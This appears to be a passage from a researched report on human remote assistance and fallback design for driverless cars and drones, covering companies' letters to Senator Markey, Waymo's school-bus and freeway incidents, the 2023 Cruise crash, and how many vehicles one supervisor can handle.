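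When a person suggests a path, the software determines whether and how to follow it. Interiano writes that Aurora's trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so, and Nuro says that its software overrides any input that could create a risk. The software can check the path against its sensor data, so it should detect a cyclist in the way, but it is less likely to detect a road closure round the next corner.

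When a May Mobility car proposes a manoeuvre that may fall outside its pre-approved behaviour, the company's staff can approve it. A hypothetical example is crossing a solid line to get round a parked van. The person is in the loop for that manoeuvre. The software must still validate the approved manoeuvre, and can reject, adjust or delay it. This check can catch anything that changed while the person was deciding, such as a cyclist drawing level with the van. It is less likely to catch a flaw in the plan, because the same software proposed it.

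Only Motional describes a command to stop. Its staff may direct a car to stop safely at an emergency scene or in unusual road conditions, and the software carries out the stop. Of the powers described in the letters, this is the closest to the veto that usually defines a person on the loop. Motional does not say whether staff can order a stop when the car has not asked for help. If they can't, the command does little about hazards that the software has missed.

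Before driving a car themselves, Tesla's staff can try more limited measures, such as changing its path, rebooting its systems or moving it a short way forwards or backwards. The software must check the connection and the state of the car, then grant access, before they can take over. A car can still run someone over at the 10 mph limit, and Tesla does not say in its letter whether the software would brake for a pedestrian the remote driver had missed.

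Waymo says that it has never used remote driving, but it has one tool that falls between a command and remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. The agent triggers the movement but does not steer continuously. Waymo says that nobody has used the tool outside training. It would be slow, since a car at 2 mph takes 11 seconds to cover 10 metres, and traffic at 65 mph covers about 325 metres in that time.

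Tesla argues that remote driving lets staff promptly move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or a field technician. Interiano argues against it on security grounds. Aurora's trucks accept no remote steering, braking or acceleration, so an intruder who broke into the system could not drive one either. Both arguments are sound, and a company has to weigh the possible need to send someone out to a stranded car, as Motional does, against the need to secure a channel that can move a two-tonne vehicle. Tesla's speed limit reduces the harm that a mistake or an intruder could cause, provided that the intruder cannot change the limit.

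### One session, step by step

Suppose a removal lorry is blocking a Waymo car's lane. The lorry is invented, but the steps follow Waymo's letter:

1. The software finds the situation ambiguous and sends a request. It may do this even if it could confidently carry on alone.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent who is certified for that type of request.
3. The agent studies the scene. The software remains in charge of the car and keeps working on the problem, and in the "vast majority" of cases it finds an answer before the agent does.
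4. If it hasn't, the agent suggests a path around the lorry.
5. The software checks the path against current conditions and follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to a general pool, and the next request may come from a different car. Waymo logs the exchange.

A video that Waymo published in 2024 shows the fifth step. A car waits before taking a route the agent suggested because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make space, the agent proposes merging again, and the car merges. The video illustrates what the companies mean when they say that a car can refuse advice, though a single example chosen by Waymo can't show how reliably the check works.

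Other companies use different procedures. A Motional car comes to a safe stop before it requests help with an unfamiliar traffic control, and sends a proposed plan with the request. The remote agent might approve the plan or suggest two lane changes to get past a congested pick-up area. Zoox's staff can see what the software detects and its planned actions. At Tesla, a passenger can also ask for help. Staff watch a queue of requests and cannot connect to a car whenever they like.

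Interiano likens Aurora's staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison between the company's agents and aircraft dispatchers, because a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish, while Waymo's agents do not continuously monitor any car. The agents therefore avoid long, dull monitoring, which wears down attention, but they join each scene in the middle. Someone who had been following the car would already know, for example, that a lorry had its hazard lights on or that a police officer had just waved the traffic through.

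Waymo's remote agents may not be on the loop at all, since the OECD's definition requires a power of veto. Waymo's letter describes no way for an agent to veto a manoeuvre that the software makes without asking, although the company withheld the exact boundaries of what staff may do. By that description, Waymo has people in the loop for a few decisions but nobody on the loop for ordinary driving. Zoox says its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a request arrives.

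### What the companies told the senator

The companies' answers to Markey on authority, location and licences varied:

| Company | Strongest remote power described | Where staff work | Driving licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Drive at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | US, held for at least three years |
| Waymo | Prompt a stopped car to creep at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Philippine for staff abroad, about half the total |
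| Motional | Direct a car to stop | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest a manoeuvre | Michigan | US |
| Zoox | Suggest a path | Several US centres | US |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | US | US |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | US |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects to Waymo's use of remote agents abroad because a foreign licence does not show that someone knows American road rules. Waymo replies that it trains these agents on local road rules, and that an entirely US-based team handles collisions and other complex events. A licence is a modest requirement, and a company could reasonably replace it with a test on the streets where its cars run. Neither side offers evidence on whether agents abroad make more mistakes.

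Working hours also differ, and may matter as much as licences. Aurora's staff work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days in a row. May Mobility's shifts last under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work.

Markey also asked how often remote sessions take place, and in what proportion of them a person's input alters the car's driving plan. None of the seven companies disclosed how often its staff help. They gave several reasons:

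- Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would reveal its engineering progress and expansion plans to competitors. It added that the raw number of requests says little about how well the software drives, because the software resolves most of them itself.
- May Mobility said that its rate changes constantly as the technology improves, and that figures from different companies aren't comparable because nobody has standardised them. It also claimed confidentiality.
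- Nuro said that a detailed public answer could create security vulnerabilities, compromise privacy or disclose proprietary information.
- Tesla skipped the question and cited trade secrets for everything it left out.
- Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies" and offered a private briefing on sensitive details.

Motional and Zoox gave no specific reason. Motional disclosed that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent. That suggests its software has become better at passing obstacles, but the total number of interactions is unknown, so the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request increased.

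Senator Markey's office argues that if people help frequently, the cars are less autonomous than the companies claim. Waymo is right that a count of requests would be a poor measure of this, since a cautious car might often request help it doesn't need. But Markey also asked for the share of sessions that change the driving plan, which would avoid that problem, and Waymo withheld that too. May Mobility's complaint about comparability is fair, though a regulator could fix it by defining what counts as a session. The trade-secret argument is harder to judge from outside. A competitor might learn something from a monthly rate for each city, but probably not much from one annual figure for a whole fleet.

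For safety, the more important number is how often remote staff give wrong advice and the car follows it. Markey asked about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional reported none, Zoox pointed to its federal crash reports, and Waymo and May Mobility treated the answer as confidential. Waymo says that TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited its programme in 2025 and found that it followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance. The audit is useful evidence about training and what staff may do, but Waymo's summary includes no error rate.

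### A wrong answer about a school bus

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), published two weeks after the date of Waymo's letter, gives details of one such error.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

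All the companies had assured Markey that their software would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox said a car would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". The senator's office is right that the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances. The software had stopped the car correctly, but it drove on after a person gave it a false answer.

The case helps show which kinds of advice a car can reject. Waymo's letter says that the software is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions, and it can test a path by looking for obstacles. It is less able to check an answer to a question, because it asks when it is unsure and would have little need to ask if it could reliably tell whether the answer was right. The road ahead of the car may well have been clear, in which case a check for collisions would have found nothing wrong. But the law makes drivers wait because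 a child may run out from beside the bus too late for any car to brake.

So the weakest form of authority in the table was enough to cause a dangerous and illegal manoeuvre. To limit the harm its staff can do, a company therefore has to consider what each answer could lead to, as well as who controls the steering. One simple precaution would be for the car to wait for a second agent to agree before it moves whenever the first says that a school bus is not loading, because a child could die if that answer is wrong, whereas wrongly confirming that the bus is loading only delays the car by a minute.

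The senator's office asks whether the agent had a US licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated information. Neither seems likely to explain the error. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's staff with Philippine licences work in the Philippines. The bus stood still with its arms out throughout, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have changed what the agent saw. The NTSB has not explained the error. Its findings are preliminary, and NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as ongoing.

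Remote advice explains only part of Waymo's trouble with school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, Waymo blamed earlier incidents on a software release from August 2025. The software could wrongly classify a car that had stopped for a bus as being in the bus's way, and the car would then drive on. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this fault and had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025.

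The Austin case came after that update, and other cases followed. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB added an incident of 25 March 2026 to its investigation. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the update had worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. These accounts do not give the number of later cars that had consulted an agent. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether Waymo's main problem with buses is its software or its staff.

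### Cars that drove into closed freeway lanes

In Austin the car at least detected that it needed help. Waymo's freeway record is a test of what happens when a car may not detect this.

In April and May 2026, at least 13 Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. One did so in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April, all after passing signs saying the ramp was closed. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo stopped freeway driving the next day and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. Its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes the incidents to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

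As in Tempe, software that has missed a problem does not request help with it. Software that recognises the zone while avoiding something else could request help, but if the reply took five seconds, a car at 65 mph would travel 145 metres in that time.

None of the sources on these entries says whether any car requested help or whether anyone consulted remote staff. Waymo's June filing does not mention remote assistance. According to NHTSA, an amended version filed on 2 July says that operational changes now "enable more Remote Assistance capability" if a car enters a construction zone. Remote staff could apparently do less before these changes.

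Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo car that drove through a construction zone in May, told CBS News that he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). A remote agent watching the same scene on a screen might also have recognised the signs, lights and police.

The June update made the software better at recognising construction zones and gave them higher priority. It also made the car slow down when it might be in one, which gives the software and any remote helper more time. Waymo added measures to keep cars out of closures that road agencies had planned. A person who marks a closure on the fleet's map protects every car before it gets there, without waiting for a request, but this doesn't help when a road crew closes a lane without notice.

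Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June, and by autumn its cars were entering closed lanes again. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, relaying a later recall filing, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The department cited three cars that had entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and one on Interstate 280 that had tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic.

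On Interstate 280, police officers intervened, and several used their cruisers to block the car's path, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The article adds that the highway patrol had no communication with Waymo about the incident. The site reposts other outlets' news, so this detail needs confirmation. Even if it is accurate, a remote agent could have been in contact with the car without the police knowing.

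Waymo suspended freeway trips across the United States and filed two more recalls on 19 November. The recalls cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes. The other concerns police hand signals and follows a crash on 8 May. A car had stopped for an officer directing traffic, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. The junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. AutoSpies, which describes the crash from Waymo's filing, doesn't mention a request for help.

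Waymo told CBS News that it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it has returned to using safety drivers for those tests.

The California order has no end date. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before the DMV will lift the order. At the end of November 2026, Waymo had not finished the remedy for closed lanes, and its freeway trips were still suspended. By 1 December, no report had appeared that the DMV had lifted the order.

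## Stopping, landing and other fallbacks

A remote assistant may answer wrongly, too late or not at all, so a driverless machine needs a fallback, an action it takes by itself when it cannot safely carry on as planned. A stop button that cuts the power, either immediately or after a controlled halt, is often enough for a fenced robot arm.

A car that loses power at 65 mph keeps rolling. If drag slows it by 0.5 m/s², it covers more than 800 metres before it stops. Hard braking stops it much sooner, but may leave it in a live traffic lane. A drone can hover only until its battery runs out, and then it has to come down. The designer therefore has to decide when the machine should stop, where it should end up and how it should get there.

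### Where a car should stop

SAE's J3016 standard calls the end state for a road vehicle a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The safety engineer Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that, despite the name, the risk does not have to be the lowest possible, and that the standard explicitly excludes safety from its scope.

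A car can stop in several places. The third column below shows which faults led General Motors' Cruise robotaxis to stop in each one.

| Where the car ends up | What it must still be able to do | Cruise's matching fault | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its lane | Brake and hold its course | Total loss of the primary driving system | Traffic may hit it, and it may block emergency crews |
| On the shoulder or at the kerb | Also detect traffic beside it and steer across | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Passengers may step out close to traffic |
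| Off the road, such as in a car park | Drive safely for perhaps several minutes | No separate category | It drives further with a fault |
| At a depot | Drive almost normally, within stricter limits | A tolerable fault in a safety system | It drives furthest with a fault |

Cruise also had an intermediate response for a partial loss of the primary system. The car slowed gradually while avoiding places such as junctions. A car with a harmless fault finished its shift.

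The resting places improve down the table, but reaching them requires more driving by a machine that has just developed a problem. The best choice is the one with the lowest total risk, counting both the journey and the wait afterwards. Suppose that moving to the shoulder carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious crash. If waiting in a motorway lane carries a 1 in 1,000 chance, the car should move. If the lane is on a quiet street and the chance is 1 in 100,000, it should stay. (These rates are invented.)

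Speed accounts for much of this difference. A driver has one second to react to a stopped vehicle 100 metres ahead at 65 mph, but eight seconds at 25 mph. In a traffic jam, stopping in lane is nearly harmless at first but becomes more dangerous when the jam clears. The type of fault also matters. A car with a failing battery can still change lanes safely if it acts soon, while a car that has lost the sensors on its right side might hit a motorcyclist while moving to the shoulder.

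### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco moved when it should have stayed still. Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's utilities regulator.

At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. Its driver fled. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, 0.78 seconds after she landed. Its left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped.

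Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too. It also suggested that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that a braking command at the moment she landed, about two seconds after the Nissan hit her, would have prevented any contact. Koopman adds that the car sped up while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone in time. The software was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, but did not allow for a collision between them.

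After the impact, the Cruise car stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then pulled forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, dragging the woman underneath it.

Exponent traced this movement to two errors. First, the software misidentified where the car had been hit, which it worked out from the object's position just before impact. The car's body hid most of the woman from the laser sensors, which detected only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side collision. Had it recorded a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. Instead, it tried to stop in the outermost lane. Second, the car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software rejected the position and drove on.

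The software needed the woman's location. Recognising her as a pedestrian would not have changed its response, because it treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person when choosing what to do after a collision.

The dragging ended because of a different fallback. As the woman's body resisted the car's motion, one wheel turned at a different speed from the others. The software treated the mismatch as a vehicle fault and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. A camera on its left side had shown her legs throughout.

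Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the incident. The pullover was a deliberate feature, which the car carried out after misjudging the situation. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

### What the remote staff knew

Cruise's remote staff were contractors in Arizona, and nobody was watching the car continuously. In Koopman's reconstruction, the staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already dragging the woman. The car stopped by itself about four seconds later, so even an immediate command from a person could have shortened the dragging but not prevented it.

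The evidence about what they saw comes from notes a Cruise employee took during interviews the following week. One remote worker had seen the woman land on the bonnet and heard bumps. Another had seen the car pulling over. The notes show that staff saw the collision and the movement, but do not establish that anyone realised the woman was under the car. This is weaker than Koopman's conclusion that the team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. Quinn Emanuel could not settle what the two workers knew, because one declined an interview and the other did not reply.

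Communication after the crash was also poor. A 14-second video that the car sent to Arizona three minutes after the crash left out the pullover. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever did. When the emergency crews arrived, they used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep the car still. A message that the car had moved with the woman underneath did not reach Cruise's wider staff until 3:45 a.m., after an engineer had examined data held by the remote centre.

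More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials later that day. Cruise played or tried to play the full video at these briefings but did not point out the dragging to its regulators. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

According to NHTSA, Cruise recalled the software on 7 November because it could try to pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still. The recall filing covers 950 driving systems, with software dating back to October 2021. Cruise said it had installed corrected software on its supervised test cars, Autonomous Vehicle International reported. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

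### Whether to wait before moving

Koopman recommends that after any collision it detects, a car wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until it has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath. He suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because critics had attacked the company over stranded cars that blocked traffic.

On a city street with a 25 mph limit, Koopman's advice is clearly better than Cruise's design because, as in the Austin school bus case, waiting unnecessarily does far less harm than moving when the car shouldn't. The remote worker may still be wrong, as happened in Austin. On a motorway, a car that stands in its lane while someone in Arizona studies the video may also be hit from behind. Because a car may not be able to wait on fast roads, it needs a reliable way to detect a person underneath, such as a sensor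 below the floor.

### Aircraft that lose their link

An uncrewed aircraft has a lost link when the radio connection to its remote pilot fails. If the onboard computer receives no valid signal for a set time, it follows instructions that the operator loaded before the flight. Some drones also follow these instructions when other faults occur.

| Response | When it is suitable | How it can go wrong |
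|---|---|---|
| Hold position or circle | The link is likely to return soon | The battery or fuel runs out |
| Return to the launch site | The way back is clear and short enough | The preset route crosses an obstacle or a crowd |
| Land immediately | The ground below is empty | People have moved into the area |
| Continue the planned route | The route is safer than any change to it | Nobody can correct a mistake |
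| End the flight deliberately | The aircraft is out of control and may reach people or other aircraft | It falls on whatever is below |

The length of the set time is a compromise. If the computer reacts to every one-second dropout, the drone will keep abandoning its trips, but if it waits 30 seconds, a survey drone flying at 35 m/s will travel more than a kilometre with nobody able to intervene.

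A lost-link procedure can also fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. It did not return as programmed and flew 23 miles, entering restricted airspace near Washington, before operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software problem.

A geofence is a boundary in the onboard software that the drone should not cross. It can work without the link, but it needs the drone's position, usually from satellite signals. The drone also needs room to turn. At 35 m/s and a bank angle of 30 degrees, a fixed-wing drone has a turning radius of about 216 metres. If the software takes a second to react, the drone needs about 250 metres to turn before the boundary.

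Parachutes make a crash less severe but its location harder to predict. A 10 kg drone that descends by parachute at 5 m/s lands with 125 joules of kinetic energy, compared with nearly 10 kilojoules after a free fall from 100 metres. But the parachute descent from that height takes 20 seconds, and an 8 m/s wind carries the drone 160 metres in that time, perhaps from a field onto a road. A parachute also needs some height to open, so it may be useless just after take-off.

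Flight termination is the last resort, in which the operator or the onboard system deliberately ends the flight, for instance by cutting the motors, to avoid a worse crash elsewhere. It has to work when everything else has failed. In July 2019, a remote pilot lost control of a 95 kg Alauda Airspeeder at Goodwood in southern England. The team operated the kill switch, which relied on a radio signal, but it had no effect. According to British accident investigators, the aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace used by flights arriving at Gatwick, until its battery ran down. It crashed about 40 metres from occupied houses.

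### An aeroplane that landed itself

Garmin Autoland is a fallback for small aeroplanes whose pilots can no longer fly. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can activate itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport, flies there, lands and brakes to a stop, while an automated voice announces its plans over the radio. It won the 2020 Collier Trophy, an American aviation award, as the first certified system of its kind, according to King Air Magazine.

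Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and landed automatically at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. The US aviation regulator said that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control and that the system had activated, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025).

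Early reports suggested that the pilots were incapacitated, probably because the automated radio message announced a "pilot incapacitation". The operator said that both had remained conscious and capable throughout, according to Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025). AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) also reports that neither was incapacitated. The pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*.

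The pilots were apparently able to fly but chose not to. That was reasonable, because a shortage of oxygen can impair a pilot's judgment without the pilot noticing. The flight shows that Autoland can complete a real emergency landing. It is weaker evidence about flights where nobody aboard can fly, because these two pilots could have taken over if the system had made a mistake.

### What a good fallback requires

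These cases suggest that a fallback should work without the link, suit the phase of the trip, be visible to the supervisor and remain open to correction.

The simplest way to test whether a car depends on the link is to disconnect it during trials. Motional says that its cars move to or stay in a safe position and stop if they lose their connection while a remote worker is helping, and Nuro's cars also come to a "safe state" after a total loss of connection. Interiano says that Aurora has plans to continue operating through network disruptions. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that stopping when the link fails shows that the cars rely on remote staff. Stopping does suggest that a company does not want its cars to carry on unsupervised, but a car that can stop safely without the link does not need remote staff to stop. Stopping causes its own problems when many cars do it together,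 as Waymo's did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

Operators should choose the fallback for each phase in advance, because neither the machine nor its supervisor has much time to compare options in an emergency. A survey drone that loses its link might land immediately if it has just taken off, fly on to an empty field if it is over a suburb, or return if it is over farmland near its base. A car should clear a level crossing before it stops, and in a tunnel it may be better to continue to the exit. Cruise had also planned its responses in advance, but its car selected the wrong one. When the diagnosis is uncertain, it is better to choose the response that would do the least harm if the diagnosis is wrong.

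Supervisors need to see what a fallback is doing in order to judge it. In the United States, an uncrewed aircraft that loses its link can transmit the code 7400 to alert air traffic controllers. Autoland's radio message served a similar purpose but gave the wrong reason. After a crash, a car should send its remote staff a full record up to the present moment, including any movement since the impact.

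Human correction matters most when the fallback makes the situation worse. The King Air's pilots could have switched Autoland off. The equivalent for a driverless car is a stop command that remote staff can give even while the car is pulling over.

### Who may override a fallback

Letting supervisors correct a fallback makes it harder to protect. If a supervisor can cancel an emergency stop, so can an intruder with the supervisor's password or a tired supervisor who has misread the screen.

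Security measures address part of this problem. May Mobility requires digital certificates for communication with its cars, and its system blocks commands that are unauthorised or have expired. Expiry matters because an instruction to move forward may be safe when sent and dangerous ten seconds later. But these measures don't stop an authorised worker from giving a wrong answer, as the agent did in the Austin school bus case.

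On slow roads, a sensible compromise is to make it easier to order a car to stay still than to order it to move. One remote worker could hold a car in place after a collision, but moving it would require a second worker's agreement and a software check. The power to hold cars also needs limits, because an intruder who stopped a whole fleet could block a city. On a motorway or a level crossing, a stop command should send the car to the nearest place where it can safely stop.

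Aircraft have no equally harmless command. If flight termination is too easy to trigger, a mistaken button press can bring down a healthy drone. But the operator may be unable to stop an out-of-control drone, as happened at Goodwood, if the system is unreliable or too hard to trigger. Designers can require the operator to arm the system before firing it, and can give it a separate receiver and power supply. They also have to consider jamming, because someone who blocks the radio signal can trigger the lost-link response without a password. That response has to be safe even when an attacker chooses the moment.

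Designers also have to decide whether pilots on board can always overrule the fallback, as Autoland allows. In March 2015, a co-pilot deliberately flew Germanwings Flight 9525 into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. A system he could not switch off might have prevented the crash. But in the 737 MAX crashes, the software was at fault and the pilots needed to overrule it. Removing the pilots' override would require much stronger evidence of the automation's reliability than one successful landing in Colorado.

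## How many vehicles one person can supervise

Companies want each remote worker to cover many machines, because a driverless taxi saves little on wages if it needs its own worker. But a person who could easily help one stopped car may be unable to help forty at once. How many machines a person can manage depends on how often they need attention, how long each intervention takes, and what a machine does while it waits.

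### Fan-out

Neglect time is how long a machine runs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it running acceptably again. Olsen and Goodrich (2003) used the two to estimate fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a delivery drone flies for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. The fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10. The supervisor helps one drone while the other nine fly, moves on to the next, and gets back to the first just as it needs help again. The "+ 1" is the drone the supervisor is helping.

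This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the drones take perfect turns and the supervisor never pauses. In practice, two drones will sometimes need help together, and one of them has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) therefore added waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits two minutes on average, the estimate drops from 10 to 9/3 + 1 = 4. A drone may wait because others are ahead of it, because the supervisor needs time to understand the situation, or because the supervisor hasn't noticed that it needs help. When Cummings and Mitchell included these waits in a simulation of several identical drones, the estimated fan-out fell by up to 67 percent, mostly because of problems the supervisor had not noticed. Even when the drones acted by default and the supervisor handled only exceptions, the estimate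 fell by 36 percent.

The formula also leaves out the time spent monitoring. A supervisor who has to catch errors that the machines don't detect, and who needs five seconds a minute to check each machine, can watch at most 12, even if none of them ever sends a request for help.

### Experiments with several machines

In experiments, the number of vehicles people can handle depends heavily on how much of the work they still do themselves. Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005) had 36 licensed pilots fly one or two simulated drones while searching for targets and monitoring the drones' systems. A second drone was a serious burden for pilots without help, but an autopilot or spoken alerts reduced the interference between these tasks.

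Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared three ways for a person to control one, two or four simulated aircraft: flying them by hand, approving the automation's proposals, or letting the automation act unless the person objected. Approving proposals had some clear advantages over the other two, so the third arrangement, human-on-the-loop control, was not the best here. But while one person can approve every action for four aircraft, they probably can't for forty.

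Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2009) asked people to direct 4, 8 or 12 simulated ground robots around a disaster site and look for victims through their cameras. Teams of eight did better than teams of four, but teams of twelve did worse than teams of eight. Workload rose with every increase in team size, and each robot achieved less. (A coordinated swarm is a different case, because one command can direct the whole group.)

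With highly automated machines, the limit is higher. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent targets. With 16 missiles, the participants performed worse on three measures and were less aware of the situation. Performance also fell markedly once people were busy more than about 70 percent of the time, a threshold that Cummings and Guerlain suggested might apply to other jobs.

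This percentage is more useful to a robotaxi company than the number of missiles, because it doesn't depend on the type of machine. Delivery companies such as Wing and Zipline also have one person oversee several drones at once. Regulators limit how many drones that person can oversee, but the limit doesn't show how busy the person is or how many problems they miss.

### Waymo's 70 agents

On 17 February 2026, Waymo said about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent if every car is running. The ratio for everyday requests could be lower, because some cars are always charging or parked, or higher, because the 70 agents include the team that handles collisions and emergency services.

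Waymo does not publish the number of running cars per agent. In its letter to Senator Markey, the company treats operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential, although it gives the number of agents and the size of the fleet. It again declined to give the ratio at a city hearing in March, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

We can still estimate the most work these agents could do by assuming that each request occupies an agent for 60 seconds and that agents are busy 80 percent of the time. Neither figure comes from Waymo.

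- 70 agents × 60 requests an hour × 0.8 = 3,360 requests an hour
- 3,360 requests ÷ 3,000 cars = about 1.1 requests per car per hour

Waymo's cars together drive more than four million miles a week, an average of about 24,000 miles every hour. Under these assumptions, the agents could answer about one request for every seven miles driven. At the 70 percent threshold that Cummings and Guerlain suggest, they could answer 2,940 requests an hour, or just under one per car.

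These are estimates of capacity, and the actual request rate may be much lower. They also depend heavily on the assumption that each interaction takes 60 seconds. Waymo says an interaction typically lasts only seconds. If the average were 15 seconds, the same agents could answer 13,440 requests an hour, or about 4.5 per car.

The staffing figures rule out people secretly driving Waymo's cars, since an agent who divided each minute equally among 43 cars would have 1.4 seconds for each. Human Progress, a website run by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, argues that the figures show that the cars handle the vast majority of driving situations without asking for help. But the figures are compatible with a car that asks for help once a day and with one that asks every 15 minutes.

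### How waits grow

Requests arrive irregularly, so some cars have to wait even when the agents have enough time on average. If requests arrived at even intervals and all took the same time, agents could be busy almost constantly without keeping any car waiting.

The simplest queueing model assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, and that their lengths vary randomly around an average. With one agent, the average wait is

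average wait = interaction time × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of time the agent is busy. At 80 percent, a 60-second request waits 60 × 0.8/0.2 = 240 seconds. The last column below applies the same assumptions to 70 agents who share one queue.

| Share of time agents are busy | Average wait, one agent alone | Average wait, 70 agents sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 minute | Almost none |
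| 80% | 4 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 2.5 seconds |
| 95% | 19 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 99% | 99 minutes | 77 seconds |

Sharing a queue greatly shortens waits, because the 70 agents are rarely all busy at once. This is a good reason for Waymo to send each request to a general pool instead of assigning 43 cars to each agent. The benefit is smaller if only some agents are certified to handle a type of request.

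With a shared queue, the average wait also gives little warning of overload. When agents go from 80 to 95 percent busy, the average wait rises by only ten seconds, but very little spare capacity remains. If demand exceeds capacity, the queue keeps growing until demand falls, more agents arrive or the cars stop requesting help.

### Why averages mislead

The queueing model assumes that one car's request for help doesn't make another's more likely. Cars in the same fleet run the same software and drive in the same city, so an event that causes one of them to request help may cause hundreds to do so.

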